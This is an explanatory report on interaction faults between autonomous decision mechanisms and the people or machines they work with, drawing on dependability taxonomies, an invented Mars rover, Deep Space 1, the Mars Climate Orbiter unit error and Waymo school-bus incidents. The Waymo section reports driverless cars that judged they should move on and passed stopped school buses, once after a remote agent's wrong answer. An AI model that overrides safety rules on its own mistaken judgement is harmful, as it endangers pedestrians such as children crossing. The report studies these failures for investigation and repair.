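# Interaction faults between autonomous decision mechanisms and the people or machines they work with

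## Faults, errors, failures and decision mechanisms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out its own actions with little human supervision, such as a planetary rover, a driverless car or a program that trades shares. Such a system can fail because a part is defective, or because the system and the people or machines around it do not fit together, even though every part works as designed. For example, a driver may wait for the car to brake when its software has left braking to the driver. Engineers call the causes of this second kind of failure interaction faults. In *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* (2005), Benjamin Lussier and colleagues at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, applied the term to machines that make decisions. They distinguished interaction faults from internal faults, which lie in a machine's own knowledge or reasoning. The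 distinction builds on older terms from the study of dependability, a system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard statement of that vocabulary. The paper grew out of a committee on terminology formed in 1980. It defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other things are the system's environment, and the system boundary separates the two. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

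Suppose a rover on Mars runs two pieces of software, a planner that works out the day's activities and an executive that carries them out step by step. A human operator on Earth sends goals to the rover and reads the results. The planner's stored data give the camera's warm-up time as five minutes, but on cold mornings the camera needs twenty. The wrong number is a fault. One cold morning, the planner schedules a photograph for five minutes after the heater starts, and this schedule, stored in memory, is an error. The executive follows the schedule and the camera takes a blurred picture, but the rover does not fail until the operator receives the picture.

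The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any point. In a warm season, five minutes is enough, so the schedules are correct and the fault is dormant. It becomes active when it produces an error. The error may cause no failure if the operator happens to cancel the photograph or a new plan overwrites the old one before the executive reaches it.

A fault can stay dormant through extensive testing. In May 1999, a program named Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe as an experiment. On the second morning, SpaceDaily reported, the program did not command the ion engine to shut down when the team expected it to. The component that issues commands had stopped while other parts of the software kept running. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, attributes this to a timing error in an exchange of information between two parts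 of the program. The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth, and the bug had never appeared. In the terms above, the timing bug was the fault, the stopped component was the error, and the engine's continued running was the failure. The team judged that it could finish the week's tests without changing the software, and six more hours of flight on 21 May completed the experiment's objectives.

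Other methods find faults of this sort better than test runs do. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied a model checker to the same software early in its development, as described in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A model checker is a tool that works through the possible sequences of events in a model of a program. This one found five mistakes in how the software handled parallel processes, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

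Havelund and colleagues call these five "errors", where Avižienis and colleagues would call them "faults". The terms vary like this across the literature. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says they lack consistent meanings across standards. It follows an international standard for software terms that puts error before fault: an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. The order used here is that of Avižienis and colleagues: fault, then error, then failure.

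### Where the boundary runs

Whether a fault is internal or external depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Suppose the rover's operator types 100 metres for a drive of 10. The mistyped command is an external fault if the system is the rover, since it comes from the environment, but an internal one if the system is the whole mission, including the operator and the ground station. On Deep Space 1, the timing bug was internal to Remote Agent as a whole, but an analyst who drew the boundary around only the component that issued commands would have found part of the trouble outside it, in its exchange with another component.

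The chain also continues from one system to the next. Avižienis and colleagues write that when a component delivers incorrect service to another, the provider's failure appears to the receiver as an external fault. The rover's bad schedule is a failure of the planner and an external fault for the executive. That fault leads to an error in the executive (the wrong step in the queue) and then to a failure of the rover. An investigator who traces such a chain back can stop at any of several points and call it the cause.

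External faults rarely do harm on their own. The mistyped 100 sends the rover over a ledge only because the executive accepts any distance without checking it against the map. Avižienis and colleagues call such a gap a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. In their basic definitions, they say a vulnerability must already be present for an external fault to cause an error, but some pages later they say only that this is "usually" so. On the strict reading, every harmful external fault involves an internal fault too, and someone has to decide which of the two to blame.

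Deciding whether a system has failed can also require judgement. A system can meet its written specification and still fail, because the specification may badly describe what the system is for. If the rover's specification demands one photograph of every target and the rover takes all of them at night, it has complied, but the pictures are useless. The fault is then in the specification. Such failures can be "subjective and disputable", according to the same paper, and people may recognise them only by their consequences.

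### What a decision mechanism is

Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004), in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, define an autonomous system as one that selects and executes actions using planning, execution control, situation recognition or diagnosis, sometimes with learning. The usual design for complex robots has three layers. The decisional layer at the top turns objectives into a plan. The executive layer breaks each step of the plan into elementary functions, reacts quickly when one of them fails, and passes the problem to the decisional layer when it cannot solve it. The functional layer at the bottom runs the sensors and motors in real time. The invented rover has the same layers, with its planner at the top and its executive in the middle.

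The 2005 paper calls the part that chooses actions a "decisional mechanism" (here, decision mechanism) and divides it into knowledge and an inference mechanism that works on that knowledge. In a planner, the two are in separate files. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner as a domain model plus a planning engine. The domain model declares the objects in the robot's world, the actions possible on them and the constraints that hold, such as how long it takes to drive from A to B, or that the antenna must point at the orbiter during a transmission. The engine is general-purpose. The one that LAAS used treats planning as a constraint problem in which each open question, such as when to drive or which target comes first, is a variable. It assigns values to the variables one at a time, checks after each that all constraints still hold, and has a plan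 when the assignments also satisfy the constraints that express the goals.

An experiment in the same work shows that knowledge and inference are separate parts, at least in a planner of this type. Powell and colleagues simulated a planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, transmit to an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point. They introduced 28 different faults into its domain model and left the engine unchanged. For each fault they ran four missions in each of four terrains and repeated the set three times, making 48 runs. A second simulated rover carried the same damaged model and, as a reserve, a differently written domain model with a second copy of the same engine. When one planner's plan failed, the software switched to the other. Using different knowledge with the same kind of engine reduced the proportion of failed missions by 41 per cent in the three easier terrains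 and by 29 per cent over all four.

In the experiment, the switching software could go back to a planner that had already failed, because a faulty planner is still useful in situations that do not activate its fault. In the hardest terrain, which had many long, thin obstacles, even the planner without injected faults often found no plan, so a missed goal is poor evidence that the domain model contains a fault.

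### Internal faults

*Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* classifies internal faults by the part of the decision mechanism they are in. Faults in the inference mechanism are design and programming faults, which any software can contain. For example, the rover's planning engine must ensure that no two activities draw on the motors' power supply at once. If a programmer writes the check so that it compares each activity only with the one listed just before it, the engine will eventually produce a plan in which the arm digs while the wheels turn, even though every fact in the domain model is true.

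Knowledge can be faulty in several ways. The designers may have overlooked a situation that the rover then meets. For example, if the domain model doesn't include dust on the solar panels, the planner will still schedule a full day's driving after a storm has halved the power. The criteria for choosing between options may also be bad. If the model ranks routes by length alone, the planner will choose a route over a steep dune instead of a slightly longer one around it, even with a perfect map. Finally, a fact such as the camera's warm-up time may be missing or wrong.

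All of these faults are present at launch, but the system can also acquire wrong information later, in operation. For example, the rover's vision software mistakes a shadow for a trench and adds it to the map, and for weeks the planner routes every drive around safe ground. This class fits the heading "internal" less well than the others do. The false trench came from another component, and it counts as the planner's fault only because it is now in the planner's own store of facts.

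### How far the scheme fits learned systems

The scheme suits planners whose knowledge a person wrote down line by line. A neural network instead learns through training, which adjusts a large set of numerical weights. The same weights both hold what the network has learned and determine how it computes an answer. The 2005 paper already notes this difficulty, at a time when neural networks were one technique among many in robotics. It matters far more for a large language model, a network trained on text, in which almost everything of interest lies in the weights.

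The concept of a fault is harder to apply to learned systems than the concept of a failure. Software engineers usually take a mismatch between expected and actual output as the sign of a bug, but *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out that a wrong classification need not indicate one, since no statistical model is right every time. When there is a bug, it may be in the program code, the software framework or the training data. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) keeps the definition of failure from Avižienis and colleagues unchanged and counts semantically incorrect text from a language model as a failure. An investigator can therefore often say that a learned system has failed without being able to identify a fault inside it.

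Some researchers have tried to separate knowledge and reasoning again inside language models. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treats an answer as the product of two phases, retrieval and then adjustment by reasoning, and reports that knowledge resides mainly in the network's lower layers while reasoning operates in the higher ones. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which covers 16 models and 24 benchmarks, concludes more cautiously that most tasks need both and that the difference between them is one of degree. Even if Yang is right, a tendency across layers is a much weaker separation than keeping a domain model in its own file, which an engineer can read, correct or replace.

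The LAAS classes still have rough counterparts in a learned system, but an engineer has to look for them in the training process rather than in the finished network. A neglected situation corresponds to a gap in the training data, such as a lack of pictures taken at dusk, and a faulty decision criterion corresponds to a badly chosen training objective.

They apply more directly to the ordinary software around the model. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, and most of such a program is conventional code. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 open-source projects for building agents and sorted them by component. They put 155 under infrastructure and reliability, 86 under reasoning and control, 67 under context and memory, and 62 under tools and integration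 (the printed counts add up to 370, not 385). Even the faults under reasoning and control are things like a misconfigured model, a wrong token count or a loop with no proper stopping condition, which a programmer can find and repair.

The sample makes that result more likely because Shah and colleagues drew it from closed issue reports and merged code changes. These would seldom record a defect in a model's weights, since changing the surrounding code does not remove it. Some of the 145 developers they surveyed noticed a gap of this kind and asked them to add semantic failures and coordination problems between agents.

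Every decision mechanism, whatever it is made of, receives and sends messages. The 2005 paper's other class of faults, interaction faults, covers problems in this exchange between a decision mechanism and another party, human or automated.

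## What separates an interaction fault from an internal fault

The term "interaction fault" already had a meaning in the study of dependability before Lussier and colleagues used it. Their definition differs enough that an investigator would classify some accidents differently depending on which one they applied.

### Two definitions

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, including whether a fault arises during development or use and whether it originates inside or outside the system boundary. They identify 31 likely combinations and call 18 of them interaction faults. All 18 are external faults that arise from the system's surroundings while it is in use. The class is broad enough to include an operator's typing error, a wrong network setting that a technician enters during maintenance, a hacker's attack and a solar flare that corrupts the memory.

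Lussier and colleagues use "interaction fault" for faults between a decision mechanism and another party, either a person or another machine. Their class is narrower in that it excludes causes such as solar flares, which involve no other party, but wider in that it includes mismatches that designers introduced during development, before the two parties interacted.

The definitions conflict over this sort of mismatch. Suppose the team behind the invented rover tests it in a desert on Earth, where messages arrive at once (a signal to Mars takes minutes). Before each drive, the rover sends its planned route to the operator for approval. The programmers worried that a lost radio link could waste a whole day, so they wrote the software to take 60 seconds of silence as consent. But according to the operator's manual, silence means "hold", and the operator may study a route for as long as she likes,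 which is usually 90 seconds.

One morning the rover sends the operator a route across a slope. It receives no reply within 60 seconds, so it sets off at ten centimetres a second. At 90 seconds the operator, having noticed loose sand, sends "stop", but the rover is already three metres along the route and its wheels are sinking.

The 2004 taxonomy classifies what went wrong differently depending on what counts as the system. If the system is the rover, the operator's silence is an external fault that arose in use, and therefore an interaction fault. The 60-second rule is an internal development fault that left the rover vulnerable to her silence. If the system is the whole mission, including the operator, the clash between the rule and the manual is an internal development fault, so it cannot be an interaction fault. Lussier and colleagues treat the clash as a single interaction fault that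 existed before the rover's first drive.

This report uses "interaction fault" in the 2005 sense, which covers faults that date from development as well as faults that arise in use. Fault, error, failure and vulnerability keep the meanings that Avižienis and colleagues gave them. Anyone can apply the 2004 definition almost mechanically once the boundary is drawn. The drawback of the 2005 definition is that it needs an argument that a fault can lie between two parties without lying in either.

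### The argument for a separate class

Call the rover A and the operator B. Let S_A be the rover's specification and S_B be the operator's manual, which serves as her specification. Let R be the joint requirement that the rover makes every drive the operator approves and no others.

A can meet S_A while B meets S_B. On the morning of the accident, the rover did what its programmers had specified, and the operator followed her manual exactly. An inspector who checked the rover against its specification and the operator against her manual would find nothing wrong.

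Even so, A and B together can violate R. This is possible whenever S_A and S_B do not jointly imply R. S_A excludes any course of events in which the rover stays put after a minute of silence, and S_B excludes any in which the operator approves a route that she has not studied. Neither excludes a course in which the rover leaves after 60 seconds and the operator objects after 90, although R forbids it.

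Tests of either party alone may therefore miss the fault. Testers checking the rover against S_A might send one reply after ten seconds, another after 59, and then none at all, and the rover would behave as specified each time. The operator's trainers have her practise on a simulated rover, which waits as long as she takes because they built it from the manual. Both parties pass. A tester who had R in mind and asked a slow colleague to play the operator might well find the fault. Even a test of the two together will miss it if the operator always answers within a minute, because the fault then stays dormant.

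Finally, a repair has to change the relation between the parties. A better map or a more powerful planner would not have saved the rover from this fault, and a more careful operator would have taken even longer to answer. What works is to bring the two conventions into line, and it does not matter which of them the team changes:

| | Manual: silence means "hold" | Manual: silence means consent |
|---|---|---|
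| **Rover: silence means consent** | The rover leaves before the operator has decided | Works: an operator who needs longer sends "hold" within the minute |
| **Rover: silence means "hold"** | Works: the rover waits for her answer | The rover waits for an answer that the operator thinks she has given |

Each convention works with one version of the other team's document and fails with the other version, so neither is wrong in itself. If both teams hear about the accident and each rewrites its own document without telling the other, the mission moves from the top-left cell of the table to the bottom-right cell and still fails.

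The wrong warm-up time stored for the camera is an internal fault, because the figure is wrong whatever the operator does. An engineer can correct it by measuring the camera, but cannot work out what silence should mean by measuring the rover.

If the programmers extend the limit to 120 seconds, the repair will only appear to work. The operator's usual 90 seconds will fit, but the two documents will still be inconsistent, and the problem will return the first time a route takes her three minutes. Checking written contracts, which state what each party assumes about the other and guarantees in return, would reveal the inconsistency. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, chose "hold" for cars that ask a remote worker for confirmation. These cars keep waiting even when a surge of requests slows the answers, as in a blackout in December 2025.

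### Does a wider boundary make the fault internal?

A critic can argue that the clash becomes internal if we draw the system boundary around the rover, the operator and her manual together. The 2004 taxonomy allows this because it treats every system as a set of components that are themselves systems, down to parts whose insides nobody needs to examine. On this view, the term "interaction fault" reflects only where an analyst happened to draw the boundary.

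The clash between the rover and the operator remains even if the system boundary is widened to include both. An engineer who searches the larger system for a defective component will still find a rover that meets S_A and an operator who meets S_B. Because neither failed by its own specification, the engineer cannot explain the accident as one component's failure spreading to another, as when the planner's bad schedule reached the executive. Lussier and colleagues would look for an internal fault in the rover's planner, and the operator's manual is still outside it.

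The critic is right that the classification depends on what one counts as a party, as it did with the timing bug on Deep Space 1. The phrase "an interaction fault" is therefore vague unless the speaker names the two parties. An investigator can check a specific claim such as "an interaction fault between the rover and its operator."

People also have good reasons to draw the boundary in different places. In December 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked Waymo for information about its cars' behaviour near school buses. NHTSA defined the system as the software, hardware, data and any related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to automated driving. A regulator that holds one company responsible for the outcome has reason to want a boundary that wide. Engineers need a narrower one to decide whether to rewrite the car's software or the instructions for its remote staff.

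### Is there always a vulnerability?

Another objection is that the operator's silence, though it came from outside the rover, did harm only because the rover had a 60-second rule. On this view, the rule is an internal fault because it is part of the rover. If every interaction fault needs an internal fault to do damage, then repairing the internal faults should be enough.

The objection depends on the claim that a vulnerability "is necessary" before an external fault can cause an error. This is the stricter of two statements that Avižienis and colleagues make about vulnerabilities. If a vulnerability is only "usually" necessary, as they write elsewhere, some interaction faults can do harm in a system that has no internal fault.

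The strict wording is hard to apply without making it meaningless, because someone can describe a protection that would have stopped almost any harmful input and call the lack of that protection a fault. Avižienis and colleagues come close to this when they compare a computer intrusion to a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding. No machine is shielded against everything, so on this reading every machine has many internal faults that no sensible engineer would repair. Avižienis and colleagues also accept that designers may deliberately leave a vulnerability in place to save money or make the system easier to use. The rover's programmers had a similar reason for their rule, since without it a broken radio link would stop all work for the day.

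Even if one accepts the strict wording, it matters how an engineer knows that something is a vulnerability. The missing check that let the mistyped 100 metres through is a weakness whoever sends the command, and an engineer could have found it by examining the rover alone. The 60-second rule is a weakness only in combination with a manual in which silence means the opposite. With a different manual, the same line of code is correct. The mistyped command therefore involves two faults, one on each side of the boundary, and both are worth repairing. In the desert accident, the supposed internal fault is the mismatch between the rule and the manual, described from the rover's side.

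The mismatch looks just as internal from the operator's side. If she is treated as the system, the rover's early departure is the external fault, and her trust in the manual is the vulnerability that let it cause harm. Whichever party is treated as the system contains the internal fault, which gives the team no reason to choose one repair over the other.

### Is the real fault a missing specification?

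The most practical objection, raised by some engineers, is that nobody wrote a specification for the rover and the operator together. If someone had written down R and derived S_A and S_B from it, the two documents would have agreed. On this account, the real fault is the missing specification. The 2004 taxonomy classifies such omissions as specification faults, along with unwarranted assumptions and inconsistencies.

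This is sound advice on prevention but a weaker argument against the distinction, because it restates the second step of the argument above, that S_A and S_B do not jointly imply R. It also confuses the origin of a fault with the fault itself. The mismatch arose because a document was missing, but writing the document now would not stop the rover from setting off after 60 seconds. Someone would still have to change the software or the manual. And R need not be missing. The mission director may have announced on the first day that the rover must never make an unapproved drive, and both teams may have agreed, each with its own idea of what approval looks like.

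Some interaction faults cannot be repaired by specifying the whole system, because nobody can specify it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but the officer was then "temporarily obstructed". Waymo could change how its cars respond to hand signals, and completed such an update on 6 November 2026, but it cannot write a specification for traffic police. Similarly, when two firms' trading programs meet on an exchange, neither firm can specify the other's program. Each party in these cases has to allow for the other's existing behavior.

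The objection exposes a real weakness in the argument, which relies heavily on the phrase "meets its own specification". If S_A only requires the rover to leave after 60 seconds of silence, the rover complied. If S_A also forbids driving without the operator's approval, the rover broke its specification on the slope, and the 60-second rule is an ordinary programming fault. Whether the same events contain an interaction fault can therefore depend on whether someone wrote that second requirement into the specification, and a vague specification ("the rover shall operate safely") leaves the classification unclear.

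### Waymo cars and school buses

The difficulty also arises in practice, as incidents with driverless taxis in Texas and Georgia show. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus displaying visual signals and to remain stopped. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

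In October 2025, Waymo's engineers found a cause for incidents of this type, which the company described in its filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed". In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to five miles an hour and went on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

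If that account is right, the fault was internal to the car's decision mechanism, because no person or other machine had sent it a misleading message. The software wrongly concluded that the car was in the way, and it prioritized moving aside over staying stopped for the bus. The second error resembles what Lussier and colleagues call a faulty criterion for choosing between options. The repair is consistent with this diagnosis, since the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

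The filing also bears on the dispute about boundaries. The car already had the feature for keeping out of the way, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the old feature sometimes responded to an obstruction that did not exist. An engineer who works on those two components could fairly call this an interaction fault between them, but it is an internal fault if the interaction being studied is between the car and the people around it.

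Eight weeks after the update was complete, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, and this time a person took part in the decision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used video to help reconstruct the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that it says may change. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles went past the bus in the lane beside it.

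The car then contacted remote assistance, a Waymo service in which people elsewhere give its driverless vehicles information or advice. The prompt read "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that had passed the bus to six. There was no crash.

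To a parent at the kerb, the January incident would have looked like many of those from the autumn, in which a driverless car stopped for a school bus and then went on too soon. In the recall, Waymo traced the decision to go to the car's own judgement that it was in the way, whereas in January the car set off after receiving a wrong answer to a question about the bus. The November update changed the car's priorities, which does not help when the car has accepted that no school bus is signalling.

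That makes the January event a strong candidate for an interaction fault between the car and the remote agent. It differs from the desert example, in which both parties did what they should, because the agent's answer was false. If the agent's task was to answer correctly, B did not meet S_B. In that case, the wrong answer counts as an external fault for the car under the 2004 definition and as a fault between a decision mechanism and a person under the 2005 definition. The two definitions agree here because the fault arose in use.

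It is less clear whether the car had an internal fault. Under the standard that the NTSB cites, remote assistance is only information or advice, and the automated system does all of the driving in the conditions it was designed for, so formally the decision was the car's. If its specification requires it to stay stopped for a school bus whatever advice it receives, the car also broke its specification, and it had an internal fault in addition to the agent's mistake. If the specification requires it to accept the agent's answer, the car complied, and the weakness is in the arrangement between the car and the agent.

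The "No" also still has several possible explanations. The agent may have misread a clear picture, or the picture may have been poor or out of date. The question may have been the problem, since it joins two questions (is this a school bus, and are its signals active?) and a single "No" does not show which one the agent meant to answer. These explanations would call for different repairs. The NTSB, which is investigating this incident and similar ones in Austin, has not chosen among them or determined the probable cause. When the investigation opened in January 2026, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that it could take 12 to 14 months.

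In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

That majority does not by itself show that the remedy failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the update and the query, so more incidents could fall in the longer period even if they had become much rarer. A count of violations also doesn't distinguish cases where the car's software judged that the car was in the way from cases where the car acted on a wrong answer. If most of the later incidents are of the first kind, the remedy was inadequate.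 If most are like the one in January, the remedy may have fixed the fault it was meant for, and Waymo has another one to fix. NHTSA has said that it will look into the causes of the later incidents and the adequacy of the remedy, and the query was still open on 20 November.

### Fault as a judgement

When the NTSB names a probable cause, it will be making the kind of judgement that Avižienis and colleagues built into their definition of a fault. Their taxonomy gives an investigator several ways to describe what the agent in Michigan did. It distinguishes mistakes, which are unintended actions, from bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. It also distinguishes accidents from incompetence. Avižienis and colleagues add that where people have been hurt or money lost, a board of inquiry or a court will probably have to decide whether incompetence was involved, and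 they allow that a whole organisation can be incompetent at its task. But when the fault is a person's action, these labels describe the action and do little to explain it.

In *A Classification of Faults Covering the Human-Computer Interaction Loop*, Palanque and colleagues (2020) extend the 2004 taxonomy to the operator, whom they treat as a system that can fail to deliver its service. Human error in operation is then a failure at the end of its own chain of faults and error states. They observe that people attribute 79 per cent of fatal aviation accidents to "human error", and that little earlier work had tried to separate the many faults that put an operator into an error state.

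Applied to the January incident, their approach treats the agent's "No" as something to explain rather than as the cause. The error state would be the agent's belief that the bus was not signalling. The fault behind it might be a dim picture, an ambiguous question, a long shift or poor training. Some of these lie in the agent and others in what the agent received from Waymo's equipment and procedures. One limit of the method is that an investigator can always look for a further cause. Its advantage is that it treats a person's mistake the way engineers treat a planner's bad schedule, as something whose cause still has to be found.

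Without such a method, investigators tend to blame the person and look no further, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, even when that person had little control over what the machine did, which protects the technology's reputation. Her argument is about how people assign responsibility, and it does not imply that operators are never at fault. An agent who had a clear view of a flashing bus and answered carelessly would deserve much of the blame.

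How investigators describe an incident also affects what changes follow. On 12 January, the remote agent gave the wrong answer, which suggests that agents need more training. It is equally true that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on after one word from a person in another state. That description suggests changing the software or the question it sends to the agent.

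## Mismatched messages

The remote agent's "No" reached the Waymo car as a well-formed answer to the question on the prompt, but the car still drove past the bus. Even when a message arrives intact, its sender and receiver can differ on what is true or what should happen next. Engineers call these differences mismatches, and they cause many interaction faults.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Lussier and colleagues took their list of mismatches from Dependable Systems of Systems, a European research project on joining together systems that different organisations had built separately. Jones and colleagues described the list in the project's *Revised Version of DSoS Conceptual Model* (2001). A mismatch can be physical, syntactic, semantic or temporal, depending on whether the two parties differ over the connection between them, the form of a message, its meaning or its timing. The invented Mars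 rover could suffer from all four:

| Kind | What differs | Example | Does a format check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | The connection | The orbiter transmits on one radio frequency and the rover listens on another | No: the rover receives nothing to check |
| **Syntactic** | The form of the message | The operator's software writes a distance as "ten" and the rover expects digits | Yes |
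| **Semantic** | The meaning | The operator sends a heading of 90, meaning due east, and the rover turns 90 degrees to its own right | No: 90 is a valid heading under both conventions |
| **Temporal** | The timing | A position fix arrives two minutes late and the rover treats it as current | Only if the message carries a time and the rover checks it |

A format check tests whether a message has the right fields, in the right order, with the right type of value in each. A program can do this without knowing what the message is about, so syntactic mismatches are the easiest to catch. Physical mismatches are usually noticed without a format check, because the message is missing or garbled. Timing needs separate rules. In *Compositional Design of RT Systems*, Kopetz and Suri treat the link between two components of a real-time system as carrying both values and timing, so a specification that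 covers only the values is incomplete.

One accident can involve more than one kind of mismatch. In the desert test, the rover and its operator interpreted silence differently, which is a semantic mismatch. This caused harm only because the operator needed more than 60 seconds to decide.

### A planner and an executive with different models

A semantic mismatch can also occur inside the rover. Its planner works with whole activities that last minutes or hours, while its executive works with turns, wheel speeds and motor currents. The designers keep the planner's model coarse because the planner has to search through many possible versions of a day, and each extra detail multiplies the number of combinations. But the two components then describe the same drive in different terms, and some information is lost whenever one passes a message to the other.

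Suppose the planner schedules a drive to a rock at 13:00, a photograph at 13:40 and a transmission to the orbiter at 14:00. According to the domain model, the transmission must start at 14:00, because the orbiter is overhead only then, but the photograph could be taken tomorrow. The executive receives the three steps and their start times, but not these constraints. When the drive takes 15 minutes too long, the executive delays both remaining steps by the same amount. The antenna starts transmitting at 14:15, after the orbiter has set.

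Information is also lost when the executive reports to the planner. During the drive, the executive recorded that the left front wheel was drawing twice its usual current in soft sand, which explains the delay. The planner's model has no term for wheel current or sand, so the executive can report only that the drive succeeded. The planner still allows 40 minutes for the same ground, and the next day's transmission fails for the same reason. Every message was valid, and both components worked as specified.

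Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center proposed a shared representation as the solution. Remote Agent, the program that controlled Deep Space 1, had separate models for planning, execution and diagnosis, which engineers had to keep consistent by hand. In a later design called IDEA, all the components use models written in one common language, whether they plan a day or a second ahead. With this design, the rover's executive would have the constraint on the transmission and could drop the photograph instead, and the planner could record that sand slows the wheels.

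Sharing one detailed model between the planner and the executive has drawbacks. A detailed model takes longer to plan with, and an executive has to react quickly. Sharing it also puts any mistake in the model into both components. If a rover's planner and executive both read the camera's warm-up time from a file that wrongly lists it as five minutes, both will use the wrong figure, whereas an executive with its own figure might refuse to take the picture. In the simulated missions of Powell and colleagues, a reserve planner reduced the number of failures because its domain model differed from the main planner's. A reasonable compromise is to share the definitions of terms, so that "drive" means the same thing to both components, and to keep some of the facts separate as a check.

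A shared model is also hard to arrange between organisations that build their systems separately. They usually write an interface document instead, which defines the form and meaning of each item their systems exchange.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that cost $125 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, had such a document. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built and operated the spacecraft, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculated its position and course. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the orbiter's loss to a file passed between the two groups.

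The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are internal flywheels. Its solar array was on one side only, so sunlight twisted the spacecraft, and the wheels built up momentum as they resisted. Thrusters fired from time to time to remove that momentum. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know how strong the push was. A ground program, SM_FORCES (for "small forces"), calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file called Angular Momentum Desaturation.

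The interface document required the impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-seconds. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 1 pound-second should have appeared in the file as 4.45. It appeared as 1, and the navigation software treated it as 1 newton-second. The software therefore counted every push at about 22 per cent of its true size.

The error understated every firing by the same factor, so it built up over the nine-month flight, whereas errors in random directions would have tended to cancel out. The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft by 180 degrees each day to cancel the effect of the sunlight, but they later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. By the time the spacecraft reached Mars, it was about 170 kilometres lower than planned.

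A format check would not have caught the wrong unit in the file. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the file because it had several format errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. Instead, the contractor emailed them when a firing was taking place, and they estimated its effect themselves. By April 1999, engineers had repaired the format and the navigators began to use the file. The wrong unit remained, even though it was apparent within a week that the data understated the effect of the firings.

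The navigators could not easily measure the size of the discrepancy. They tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which measures only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The orbiter also calculated the velocity change from each firing, in the correct units, and transmitted the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these figures until long after launch. If anyone had compared them with values calculated from the file, the ratio would have been about 4.45 every time, which an engineer would probably have recognised as a conversion factor.

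People also missed several chances to catch the problem. The navigators discussed the conflicting data by email instead of reporting them through the project's formal anomaly procedure. In a later account, NASA (2009) puts much of the blame on testing that never confirmed the software met its requirements.

The last course correction, on 15 September 1999, was supposed to bring the orbiter to within 226 kilometres of Mars at its closest approach. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was 110. The spacecraft could survive at 80, so this estimate still left some margin. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but nobody had prepared the procedures for one. On 23 September, the signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never returned. With the corrected unit, the calculated altitude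 was 57 kilometres. The navigators raised the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, and the wrong unit was discovered two days later.

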